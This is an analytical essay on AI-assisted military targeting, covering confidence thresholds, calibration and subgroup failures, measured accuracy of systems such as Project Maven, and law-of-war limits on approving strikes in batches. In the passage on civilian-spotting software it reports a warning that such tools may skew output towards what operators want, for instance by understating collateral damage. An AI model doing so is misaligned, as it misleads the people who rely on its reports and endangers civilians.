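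Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning in which the routing rule takes the reviewer's abilities into account. The system estimates whether a particular person is likely to do better than the machine, whereas a plain threshold uses only the machine's uncertainty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

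*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that learns which expert to consult. The researchers sorted human labels for small photographs into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten categories. They also added noise to the photographs. The method learned to send each picture to a better-suited expert, and the experts it consulted were substantially more accurate as a result. A targeting staff might likewise send radar identifications to a radar specialist. But the experiment used everyday images and simulated experts, and the method had correct answers to learn from.

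*To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with a limited pool of experts, so the burden of sending them a case also depends on how busy they already are. In targeting, this logic would lower the threshold on the first night of a war, when the queue is longest, which may also be when the incoming data least resembles what the software was trained on.

In the same work, the system gets human feedback only on the cases it defers, and gets it late. The hybrid scheme also has this problem. Reviewers' verdicts can improve how the software handles doubtful labels, but they provide no information about errors in the batch tier unless someone audits it.

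### What happens to a thousand nominations

With a threshold of 0.90, the software might accept 800 of 1,000 nominations and escalate the other 200, for a coverage of 80 percent. If 2 percent of the accepted labels are wrong, 16 mislabeled targets stay in the batch tier and no reviewer examines them.

Suppose the software labels 900 of the 1,000 nominations correctly. A perfect ranking would put all 100 errors among the 200 escalated nominations, leaving none in the batch. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the shortfall in accuracy from this ideal the selective classification gap, which here is 2 percentage points. If the software labeled only 700 correctly, even a perfect ranking would leave 100 errors in the batch, because only 200 of the 300 errors could be escalated.

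If the weather changes or the enemy starts using a different vehicle, the error rate among accepted labels could rise to 10 percent while the scores stay the same. The batch would then contain 80 wrong targets instead of 16, but the software would escalate the same number of nominations, so reviewers would see no change in the length of their queue.

A threshold of 0.90 treats one wrong strike as equivalent to ten reviews. The original 16 errors therefore count as 160 reviews, far fewer than the 800 needed to check the whole batch. After the change, the 80 errors count as 800 reviews, so batch approval saves nothing even with this weighting. If one wrong strike counted as 100 reviews, the original 16 errors would count as 1,600, twice the number needed to check the whole batch.

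### Why high scores can be wrong

The derivation treats the software's score as a true probability, which is valid only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.90 are right 90 percent of the time. Testers usually measure this by grouping labels with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its labels that are right. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule performs badly when estimates of those probabilities are far off.

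Rabanser and Papernot tested recalibration on three image classifiers of different sizes, trained on photographs in 100 categories. A standard rescaling brought the scores closer to the true success rates but hardly improved the choice of which cases to accept, because it left the order of the cases almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the choice more, since it moved some of the errors down the ranking. These comparisons had the same share of cases accepted under each method. With a fixed threshold of 0.90, however, lowering inflated scores by rescaling would push more nominations below the threshold, so reviewers would see more of the errors, along with many more correct labels.

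Calibration can also fail after testing, most obviously when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tried their classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the changes grew, accuracy among the accepted cases fell further below the ideal, and they describe the classifiers as "over-confidently wrong". *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* notes that early attempts to use a fixed reject threshold on drifting data brought no significant improvement.

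Objects the software has never seen are a separate problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell known classes apart, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A typical classifier handles only ambiguity. It divides a total score of 1 among the labels it has, so if these are "launcher", "tank" and "lorry", it must give one of them to a picture of a mobile crane. It might score the crane 0.95 for "launcher" because of its long boom. The usual remedy is a second program that compares each input with the training data and sets aside anything too unfamiliar. This would add a fourth trigger to the hybrid scheme.

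Enemies also try to fool the software with decoys and camouflage. A good decoy looks like a typical launcher, so it should get a high score and stay in the batch tier. Camouflage mostly makes the software miss real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Missed targets are a military problem, but civilians are at risk when an ordinary vehicle happens to resemble a launcher as closely as a good decoy does.

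Confidence scores can be accurate on average but too high for a rare class. For example, a system might give 1,000 labels a score of 0.95, 980 of them for lorries and 20 for mobile radars. If 941 of the lorry labels and 9 of the radar labels are right, the overall accuracy is 95%, which matches the score, even though 11 of the 20 radar labels are wrong.

The score measures confidence in the label, not in the decision to attack, so even a perfectly calibrated score would not have shown that the storehouse had become a school.

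### Averages that hide subgroups

Selective classification can make things worse for some groups while the overall figures improve. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an insidious failure, because a system that abstains generally becomes more accurate on average and so appears to be working. Here is how it could happen with 900 nominations in open country and 100 in towns:

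| | Right before thresholding | Right among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 855 of 900 (95%) | 740 of 750 (99%) |
| Towns | 60 of 100 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Total | 915 of 1,000 (92%) | 765 of 800 (96%) |

In open country the wrong labels mostly have low scores, so the threshold removes them. In towns many wrong labels have high scores, and the threshold removes more correct labels than wrong ones. The numbers are invented, but the 2020 work warns about this pattern, and here the errors concentrate where most civilians live. The researchers found that abstention can still work well when the model is already equally accurate for every group. It would be sensible for any military to test for equal accuracy before setting a threshold, if it had enough labelled images from towns.

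Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without requiring calibrated scores. Testers take images with known labels, measure how poorly the software's scores fit each true label, and find a limit that about 95 percent of the images fall within. For a new image, the method lists every label that falls within the limit. If the new image comes from the same source as the test images, the list includes the true label at least 95 percent of the time. A routing rule could accept a nomination when the list contains exactly one label and escalate it otherwise. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) is one attempt to use this method to provide error guarantees for the reject option.

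However, the 95 percent is an average over all images. With 1,000 nominations, the lists could miss the true label for 27 of 900 in open country and 23 of 100 in towns. Those 50 misses satisfy the guarantee, but the miss rate in towns is 23 percent. The misses could also cluster among the accepted cases. If 500 nominations have lists with a single label and all 50 misses are among them, the error rate in the batch is 10 percent. Testers can calibrate separately for towns only if they have the images and think of the subgroup in advance.

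Newer methods deal with some of this. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) directly covers the error rate among accepted cases, along with the share accepted, but its theory does not cover changing conditions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that if the data can change in any way, a guarantee needs either further assumptions or a system that declines to act in some cases.

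*Certify or Refuse* (2026) relies on further assumptions. It uses unlabelled data from the new setting and then either certifies a threshold or refuses to. Sending every case to a person does not count as a success, because the machine then answers nothing. The method assumes that the mix of inputs may change but that the meaning of a given input does not. A change from sand to snow might satisfy this assumption if the training data included enough snow. Decoys violate it, because an image that used to indicate a launcher now often indicates a plywood copy. *SHIFT-JEV* adapts to each new set of conditions, but it needs correctly labelled examples, and on the first night of a campaign those would arrive after the strikes.

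### Measured accuracy of military systems

An experimental US Air Force target recognition program was overconfident in a test reported in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* cites Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, on what happened. The program worked well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was 90 percent confident but right only "maybe about 25 percent of the time", which Simpson blamed on its training data.

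Simpson was describing a test in which the sensor and angle were deliberately changed, although Military Times later wrote that the program had 25 percent accuracy in "real conditions". He gave no sample size and did not name the program, and his accuracy figure was clearly approximate. His account is weak evidence of how accurate today's systems are, but it shows how far confidence scores can diverge from actual accuracy after a change that sounds modest. With a threshold of 0.85, all labels scored at 0.90 would have stayed in the batch tier, and about three-quarters of them would have been wrong.

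Figures for Project Maven cover a longer period and are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its combat trials began in December 2017. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, Kraus (2026) writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because software can find most of the lorries in a video and still mistake many other things for lorries.

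Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the algorithms were less accurate outside the desert. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the models, which took time. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale. One model can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says accuracy at sea still falls short of what anyone would want, partly because a drop of spray on a drone boat's only camera can spoil the tracking.

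The most useful comparison of Maven with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' summary, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, while Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The summary includes no human figure for those conditions, so it is unclear how much a reviewer would have helped. The data are also more than two years old. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, says on an undated web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, that it has improved them to "meet or exceed" human performance. That may well be true, but the agency gives no figures or test conditions to support the claim.

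In 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that the Avengers platform could identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, the ministry still gave that figure in August 2026, and the system processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month. The Ukrainian government site Digital State says Avengers can also detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow and low light, but it gives no separate figures for these conditions.

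The 70 percent is a detection rate, meaning that the software finds 70 of every 100 enemy vehicles in view. If it finds those 70 and also marks 5 tractors as enemy vehicles, about 7 percent of its identifications are wrong; if it marks 50 tractors, about 42 percent are wrong. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to set a threshold. Anyone approving a batch needs the percentage of identifications that are wrong, broken down by confidence score and by conditions.

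Independent testing might supply it, but the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has no chapter on Maven in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office does say that the test plans it approves commonly cover too little of the operational environment, including arctic and tropical conditions. Maven's record in the Philippines and in Ukrainian snow suggests that a confidence threshold most needs testing in such conditions.

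Weak recognition of moving or hidden objects may have mattered less in Iran, where many targets were fixed installations. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets.

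## The case for sending only risky targets to individual review

Supporters of the hybrid scheme accept that some wrong targets will stay in the batch tier. They think uniform review is worse, because a staff that gives every nomination the same few minutes will miss more of the errors that kill civilians. Few of them, however, have argued in print for approving low-risk targets without individual review. Most officers and scholars who make similar arguments want extra scrutiny for risky strikes, and several still want a person to approve each of the others. The case for batch approval largely extends their arguments.

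### Where judgment is worth most

In 2010 Houston Cantwell, a US Air Force pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules of engagement allowed him to bomb them. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he held back because the fire seemed ineffective and his bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings too. A gunship dealt with the positions 15 minutes later. A review trigger for nearby civilians could have flagged that strike, but somebody still had to notice that the convoy was coping and that a better weapon was close.

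Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes a similar division in British doctrine. The legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and the policy adviser whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lead local people to stop helping it. These questions arise far more often over a compound in a crowded district than over a radar on a hilltop, so supporters would have reviewers spend their time on the compound. Trials in breast screening have tested a similar way of dividing reviewers' time.

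That time is scarce. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that requiring a person at every step can overload people already under stress and so cause accidents.

Concentrating review on risky targets helps only if the routing rule escalates enough of the errors and reviewers catch enough more of them with extra time. In the earlier invented example, the software escalated 200 of 1,000 nominations, including 84 of the 100 wrong ones. With 167 hours available, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each of the 1,000 or 50 minutes on each of the 200. Suppose they catch 40 percent of errors in ten minutes and 70 percent in 50. Reviewing all 1,000 leaves 60 wrong targets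 undetected. Reviewing only the escalated ones leaves about 41, including the 16 in the batch that nobody reviews individually.

The advantage disappears if the longer review catches less than about 48 percent, as it may unless the extra time comes with extra evidence.

*Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, challenges the premise that people are most useful where the stakes are highest. It argues that human oversight works better as a backstop in routine settings, where people can see errors and revisit decisions, than in a crisis, when they have little time and incomplete information. This is a real problem for sending people the hardest cases. Supporters can answer that high-stakes decisions need not be rushed, and that taking away the easy cases is one way to give reviewers more time.

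### Delegation, to officers and then to software

Commands already match the approver to the risk, through collateral damage estimates and the STAR process for sensitive targets. David Deptula, a retired air force general, has described what happens without such delegation. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghan war, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. In 2015, planners told him that approving a strike in Syria could take more than 45 days, because for some targets the rules required complete certainty of no collateral damage.

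His complaint supports letting junior officers approve low-risk strikes, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to look at them. A junior officer who examines a target may notice something that a rule would miss.

Supporters can point to automated air defences such as the Phalanx as a precedent without that officer, although, as Summers notes, these work only in narrow conditions that people set beforehand. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) also accepts machine speed against missiles and swarms. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is one of the view's clearest advocates because he wants to slow the process down only where decisions are irreversible.

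He is a reluctant one, however, because he wants people to keep control of lethal decisions and warns that the commander never sees what the software filters out. The air-defence precedent also has limits. People have seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, but often hours to decide whether to strike a fixed radar. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) also recount in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Patriot batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew.

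*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by INSS at the US National Defense University, proposes a version of graded delegation that stops well short of batch approval. It would give software more latitude in gathering and classifying intelligence, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. It therefore grades autonomy partly by the stage of the operation, and a low-risk target would still need a person's approval.

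### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. Bloomberg reported on the text on 25 June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, says that a human operator currently initiates each action and that the new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives the wording as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also reports that the doctrine seeks a faster tempo and warns against relying too heavily on AI output.

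If a person only monitors strikes, inattention lets a strike go ahead, whereas it would prevent one that the person had to start. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that under realistic conditions such monitoring turns into rubber-stamping.

It is less clear whether the doctrine applies this to strikes, because a "step" could be as harmless as sending a drone for a second look. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, describes commanders who have perhaps a few seconds to veto an engagement. Amoussou does not claim that much, and a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Wondrasek also cites a War on the Rocks article in which Craig Albert describes the monitor's work as supervising the software's recommendations and watching for changes, such as civilians suddenly surrounding a target.

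Neither account mentions sorting targets by risk or approving a class of them at once, so the doctrine only partly helps supporters. It seems to accept that a person may supervise an action without starting it, but the reporting does not establish which targets this would cover. The changes are already spreading, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces that its targeting doctrine now includes updates from the joint publication.

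In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". A supporter of batch approval could read "critical" as leaving room for it, although the official did not define the word.

### A rule that people can inspect

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a commander who receives an AI recommendation at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to decide. The recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94 and comes from software supplied by an ally. No standard procedure exists, so he makes up questions for his legal officer and the ally's intelligence staff. The strike goes well, but according to the article he was lucky, and the next commander may invent a worse procedure.

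Under a written rule, every commander would have to answer the same questions, however tired. The Cove proposes requiring a second authority for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of collateral damage or probable civilian harm. Units would also keep a record of each AI-derived strike, naming the model, its confidence, the evidence checked and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would collect these records and use them to revise doctrine, which it can't do with an officer's unrecorded habits. If headquarters found from them that "launcher" labels near farms were often wrong, one change to the rule would correct every later case.

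Consistency also spreads mistakes, because a badly chosen distance causes every target of the same kind to be misjudged until somebody notices, whereas tired officers misjudge only some targets. The Cove's threshold adds a second person to risky strikes without removing the first person from the others, so defending it means defending a more cautious scheme than the hybrid.

### Software that looks for civilians

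Supporters also argue that software can spot civilians near a target faster than analysts can, which would make the low-risk label more reliable. Palantir's "collateral concern check" searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. The military customer chooses the radius, the number of checks and the data sets, which always include the no-strike list. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they would like to add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers, because the no-strike list can be out of date. Analysts could hardly review that much material by hand in the time available.

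The engineers are very likely right about speed, but accuracy is harder to judge because this was a vendor's demonstration and the magazine gives no error rates. A circle without phone signals may still contain small children, or a whole neighbourhood whose network has failed. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software may also skew its output towards what operators want, for instance by understating collateral damage.

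A sensible precaution would be to let the software add nominations to the review queue but never remove them. A false alarm would then take up some of a reviewer's time, and if the software missed a civilian, the other triggers would still determine whether the nomination was reviewed individually.

### From radars to people

An isolated military radar is the best candidate for batch approval. Its signal helps to identify it, it may stand in one place for years, and nobody lives close enough to be harmed by the strike. A second reviewer would probably study the same signal and picture while the radar kept guiding missiles towards aircraft. A warship far from shore is nearly as good. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use the civilian-spotting tools against an invasion force crossing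 the Taiwan Strait.

Individual review could be of some use even for radars and warships, because airports and weather services also have radars, and merchant ships share the sea with warships. It could be much more useful for other classes of target.

| Class | What makes it a military target | What may change after approval | What a reviewer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated radar | Its type and function | Little, if it is fixed | Rule out a civilian radar |
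| Warship at sea | Its type and flag | Other ships may come close | Check the surrounding traffic |
| Vehicle | Often its load or its users | Its location and passengers | Watch who gets in and where it goes |
| Building | Often its present use | Its use, with no visible sign outside | Compare recent evidence from several sources |
| Person | Their status or conduct | They may surrender or join their family | Question the evidence behind the identification |

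Correctly labelling an object a radar nearly settles whether it is a military target, but a correct label such as "lorry" or "man carrying containers" leaves the question open. Just Security reports that in November 2023 an Israeli missile near the Lebanese border killed a grandmother and three granddaughters who had been handling water jugs, and that in April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. A building's use can also change. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far on the Minab school strike points more to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases than to a discrete AI error.

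The argument is therefore strongest for a fairly small group of targets. Air-defence targets made up only about 12 percent of the White House's count for Iran, and some may have stood near homes. A batch tier limited to isolated radars and ships would probably save far less review time than its supporters hope. To save more, a commander would have to include types of target for which the argument is weaker.

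### Whether the saved time goes to review

The hybrid scheme doesn't require a commander to spend the saved hours on the hard cases. He could instead strike more targets or employ fewer reviewers. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper described the assault in Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Kane and Chaudhry report that Project Maven has since put its pace at 5,000 targets in a single day, and that intelligence officials want to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. At ten minutes per decision, that rate would require 167 reviewers working at once.

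The way militaries measure success also favors speed. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* lists as a lesson of recent research that time is the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict pointed Air & Space Forces Magazine to a Washington Post investigation of the war in Gaza. The investigation found that Israel used AI to generate targets and keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting a list it had compiled over years.

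If the invented example grows to 5,000 nominations with no added reviewers, the 1,000 escalated cases get ten minutes each, and reviewers catch 168 of the 420 errors among them. The batch contains another 80 errors, so 332 wrong targets are approved, compared with 60 when the staff gave each of the original 1,000 a brief review. The share of approved strikes that are wrong rises only slightly, from about 6 to 7 percent, but the number of wrong strikes more than quintuples.

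One reply from supporters is that striking more targets may be the right use of the time saved, if it shortens the war or stops attacks. Deptula asks how many people died because American forces let Mullah Omar escape. That is a fair argument for striking correctly identified targets, but it doesn't justify the additional strikes on misidentified ones.

The other reply is that commanders can protect the saved time by setting a minimum review time for each escalated case and holding back nominations when the queue is full. An article in Small Wars Journal makes a related demand for realistic time standards in automated legal reviews. These limits would work in theory, but they would slow the campaign when commanders most want speed, so someone senior enough to make them comply would have to order it.

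### Comparing the scheme with careful review

The hybrid scheme compares well with review by someone who has seconds to veto a strike, whom Small Wars Journal calls a "procedural cog". But the Pentagon's standard is higher. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 230-page manual from 2016, which warns that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States. Critics can reasonably ask how the hybrid compares with review that meets this standard.

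In the invented example, spending 50 minutes on each of the 1,000 nominations would take 833 hours and leave 30 wrong targets, compared with 41 under the hybrid. The additional 667 hours would prevent about 11 wrong strikes, or one for about every 60 hours of review. If the hours are available, that is little time to spend to prevent a wrong strike.

Supporters answer that in war there isn't enough time to review every target individually. This is convincing for a launcher that is about to move, but much less so for a fixed site that has been on a list since before the war. Supporters can add that the older process also killed civilians. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed ten civilians. But Crootof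 treats these mistakes as preventable, which suggests that the earlier reviews should have been better and gives little reason to drop them.

The best answer from supporters of batch approval is to limit it to targets such as isolated radars. If only one in 1,000 of those nominations were wrong, spending the same 667 hours on individual review would prevent about half a wrong strike, so preventing one would take nearly 1,200 hours. A mistaken strike on an empty hilltop might also kill nobody. But as with very high confidence thresholds, proving such a low error rate would take thousands of individual checks, which would use up many of the hours that batch approval saves.

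## The case that a person must judge every target

Supporters of batch approval compare hours of review with wrong strikes, which assumes that a military may trade one for the other. Critics reject that assumption because they hold that the law of war imposes duties for each target separately. Some add that killing a person whom nobody has considered is wrong in itself, however low the error rate.

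### Verifying each target

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the targets are military and have no special protection. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty, but Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, notes that the duty is also part of customary law, which binds them too.

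The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Each strike made after a commander signs a target list is an attack or part of one, though signing the list is not. A commander who signs for 400 targets has to make sure someone has verified all 400 as far as feasible.

The person who approves a list of targets doesn't have to check them personally. The article covers planners as well as deciders, so an intelligence officer who confirmed last month that a bunker holds ammunition has done part of the checking. Approving a whole list with one signature can be lawful if staff have checked each entry. The legal difficulty arises when software nominates a target and nobody examines it, which the hybrid scheme allows in its batch tier.

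The word "feasible" gives commanders some discretion. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. If a launcher is about to drive off, checking the latest drone picture may be all that is feasible. Much more is feasible for a barracks that has been on a target list for two years, and approving both in one batch does not lower the standard for the barracks.

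It is less clear whether review counts as unfeasible when the commander's own choice of pace prevents it. Suppose he orders 1,000 strikes for the first day with enough staff to check 300. The other 700 checks are impossible only because he ordered so many strikes at once. Surprise is a genuine military reason for hurrying some of them, since a radar that survives the first day can help shoot down aircraft on the second. It is a poor reason for hurrying strikes on most industrial targets, because a factory can't move or fire back.

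Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that better technology can also make the legal duty stricter, because it makes more precautions feasible. They cite a Pentagon report that a new AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. At that rate, a check that used to take an hour would take about two minutes, and a commander would have less excuse for skipping it. They add that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

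### Doubt

Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. The United States long denied that customary law included such a presumption. In 2023, however, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual and now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

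A confidence threshold requires a numerical limit on doubt, which the treaty does not provide. At a threshold of 0.90, a target with a one-in-ten chance of being mislabeled does not go to a reviewer. Britain declared that only "substantial" doubt counts, but it gave no number either. The confidence score also measures confidence in the label, not in whether a person is a civilian.

Reviewers must also follow the legal presumption of civilian status. When a routing rule sends a doubtful nomination to a person who cannot resolve a doubt about civilian status, that person must reject it. Being unable to disprove a nomination is not a reason to approve it.

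Batch approval creates a further problem that the drafters of 1977 probably did not foresee. In the earlier invented example, software accepted 800 labels, 2 percent of which were wrong. A commander who knows that error rate can be 98 percent sure of any one target, but he also knows when he signs that about 16 of the 800 are wrong. Since the law assesses each attack separately, his confidence in each target might be enough. But critics can fairly answer that Article 57 requires him to do everything feasible to verify targets, however accurate the labels already are, and that expecting 16 errors gives him an obvious reason to look for them.

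### Proportionality

Proportionality is the rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. It comes after verification, because nobody can weigh a target's value without knowing what the target is.

Weighing each attack separately prevents valuable targets from making up for bad ones. Suppose a batch contains 99 isolated radars, where no civilian deaths are expected, and one nearly empty fuel store, where three are expected. The average is only 0.03 expected deaths per strike, but the strike on the fuel store is probably unlawful.

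Planners can legitimately assess some targets as a group. Britain and several other states declared that they would judge military advantage from an attack as a whole, rather than from isolated parts. If six radars cover one air corridor, destroying five may achieve little, so planners can reasonably weigh the six together. This reasoning applies to a coordinated attack, but not to a list of targets that have nothing in common except that a routing rule rated them low-risk.

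Article 51 also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. The rule covers where bombs fall and does not mention how targets are approved, but it addresses a danger that batch approval also raises, that attackers will fail to consider the civilians between the targets.

### The Red Cross position

In a 2026 position paper on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross maintains that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Sari describes and disputes this position in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

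The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks. But an autonomous weapon picks its targets after a person has switched it on, so the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its period of operation, would be lawful. Nobody could be satisfied of that without tight limits on target types, area, duration and situation. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December, also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

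Approving an open class of targets raises the same problem. A commander might be satisfied in advance about every warship of a certain type in an empty stretch of sea for six hours, but could not be about every drone workshop in a city for a month.

The ICRC's position is therefore less demanding than the view that a person must look at every target, because it allows a machine, within tight enough limits, to pick out individual objects that no person has examined. At least by implication, it is stricter about software that only recommends targets, because people can still judge each recommendation before the strike, and the ICRC's principle would require them to determine that the attack is lawful.

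### What Sari thinks a machine may do

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that it is what the weapon will hit.

Under the fourth task, the duty applies to the specific target. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still determine whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Sari cites the treaty's wording and national manuals in support. Norway's manual, for instance, requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack. Appeal judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, similarly considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object.

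This part of his analysis makes batch approval of an open class harder to defend. Nobody can verify a launcher before it is found, so the commander cannot complete the duty by signing, and someone or something has to finish it later. If the list is closed, however, staff can complete all four tasks for each of its 200 entries before the commander signs.

The other part is more favourable to automation, because Sari sees nothing in Article 57 that reserves all this work for people. He cites the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set the confidence required for a match. The Harpy then gathers and assesses the information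 and selects a particular radar.

Sari would allow this delegation only where the operator can anticipate how the system will perform the task and account for its performance afterwards. This is a demanding test, which the Air Force program with 90 percent confidence and about 25 percent accuracy would have failed as soon as the sensor angle changed.

### Three options for a routing rule

If some legal duties arise only after an autonomous weapon is active, Sari sees three ways to meet them: return control to a person, let the system make the assessment, or have it disengage in situations it cannot handle. Each option has a counterpart in how target nominations are routed, although Sari was writing about weapons.

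Returning control means escalating the decision to a person. Sari thinks this defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon because it slows the attack. That objection is much weaker for fixed targets on a list.

The hybrid scheme lets the system make the assessment for everything in the batch tier. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make proportionality judgments, which involve values as well as facts. A routing rule is meant to avoid the need for these judgments by keeping any strike that might harm civilians out of the batch, but this works only if every kind of civilian harm sets off a trigger. In the invented list of ten nominations, the launcher under a road bridge went to a reviewer only because its confidence score was 0.71. With a score of 0.95 it would have stayed in the batch, since the data showed no civilians within 200 metres and no protected site within 6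 kilometres. But the strike would probably have damaged the bridge, and expected damage to a civilian object also requires a proportionality assessment, so the invented rule needs another trigger to cover such damage.

Disengaging would mean dropping flagged nominations instead of reviewing them. It would drop five of the ten, including the command post in an office block, which a reviewer might have approved with conditions. This option requires the least from the software and needs no reviewers, but it gives up the most targets. A short-staffed commander could use it on the first night of a war, leaving the flagged targets alone until somebody has time to examine them.

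### Where Sari and the ICRC disagree

The two agree that the law binds people, that machines can collect and compare data, and that classifying a type of target in advance is not enough.

Sari has three objections to the ICRC's position. First, a system that compares an object with a stored profile is already doing some of the verification that the law requires, so technical work and legal judgment overlap. Second, there is no specific target to verify at activation. Third, the ICRC itself wants information gathered up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it, but once an autonomous weapon is on its way, only the weapon can do that. Sari argues that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which is not what the ICRC proposes.

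The last objection is hard to answer. The first is weaker where the target class is narrow. If everything that emits a certain signal in a stretch of desert is a military radar, the legal question was settled before launch, and checking whether a signal matches is a factual task that the ICRC can fairly call technical. A match settles much less in a town, where a correct label often doesn't show how an object is being used.

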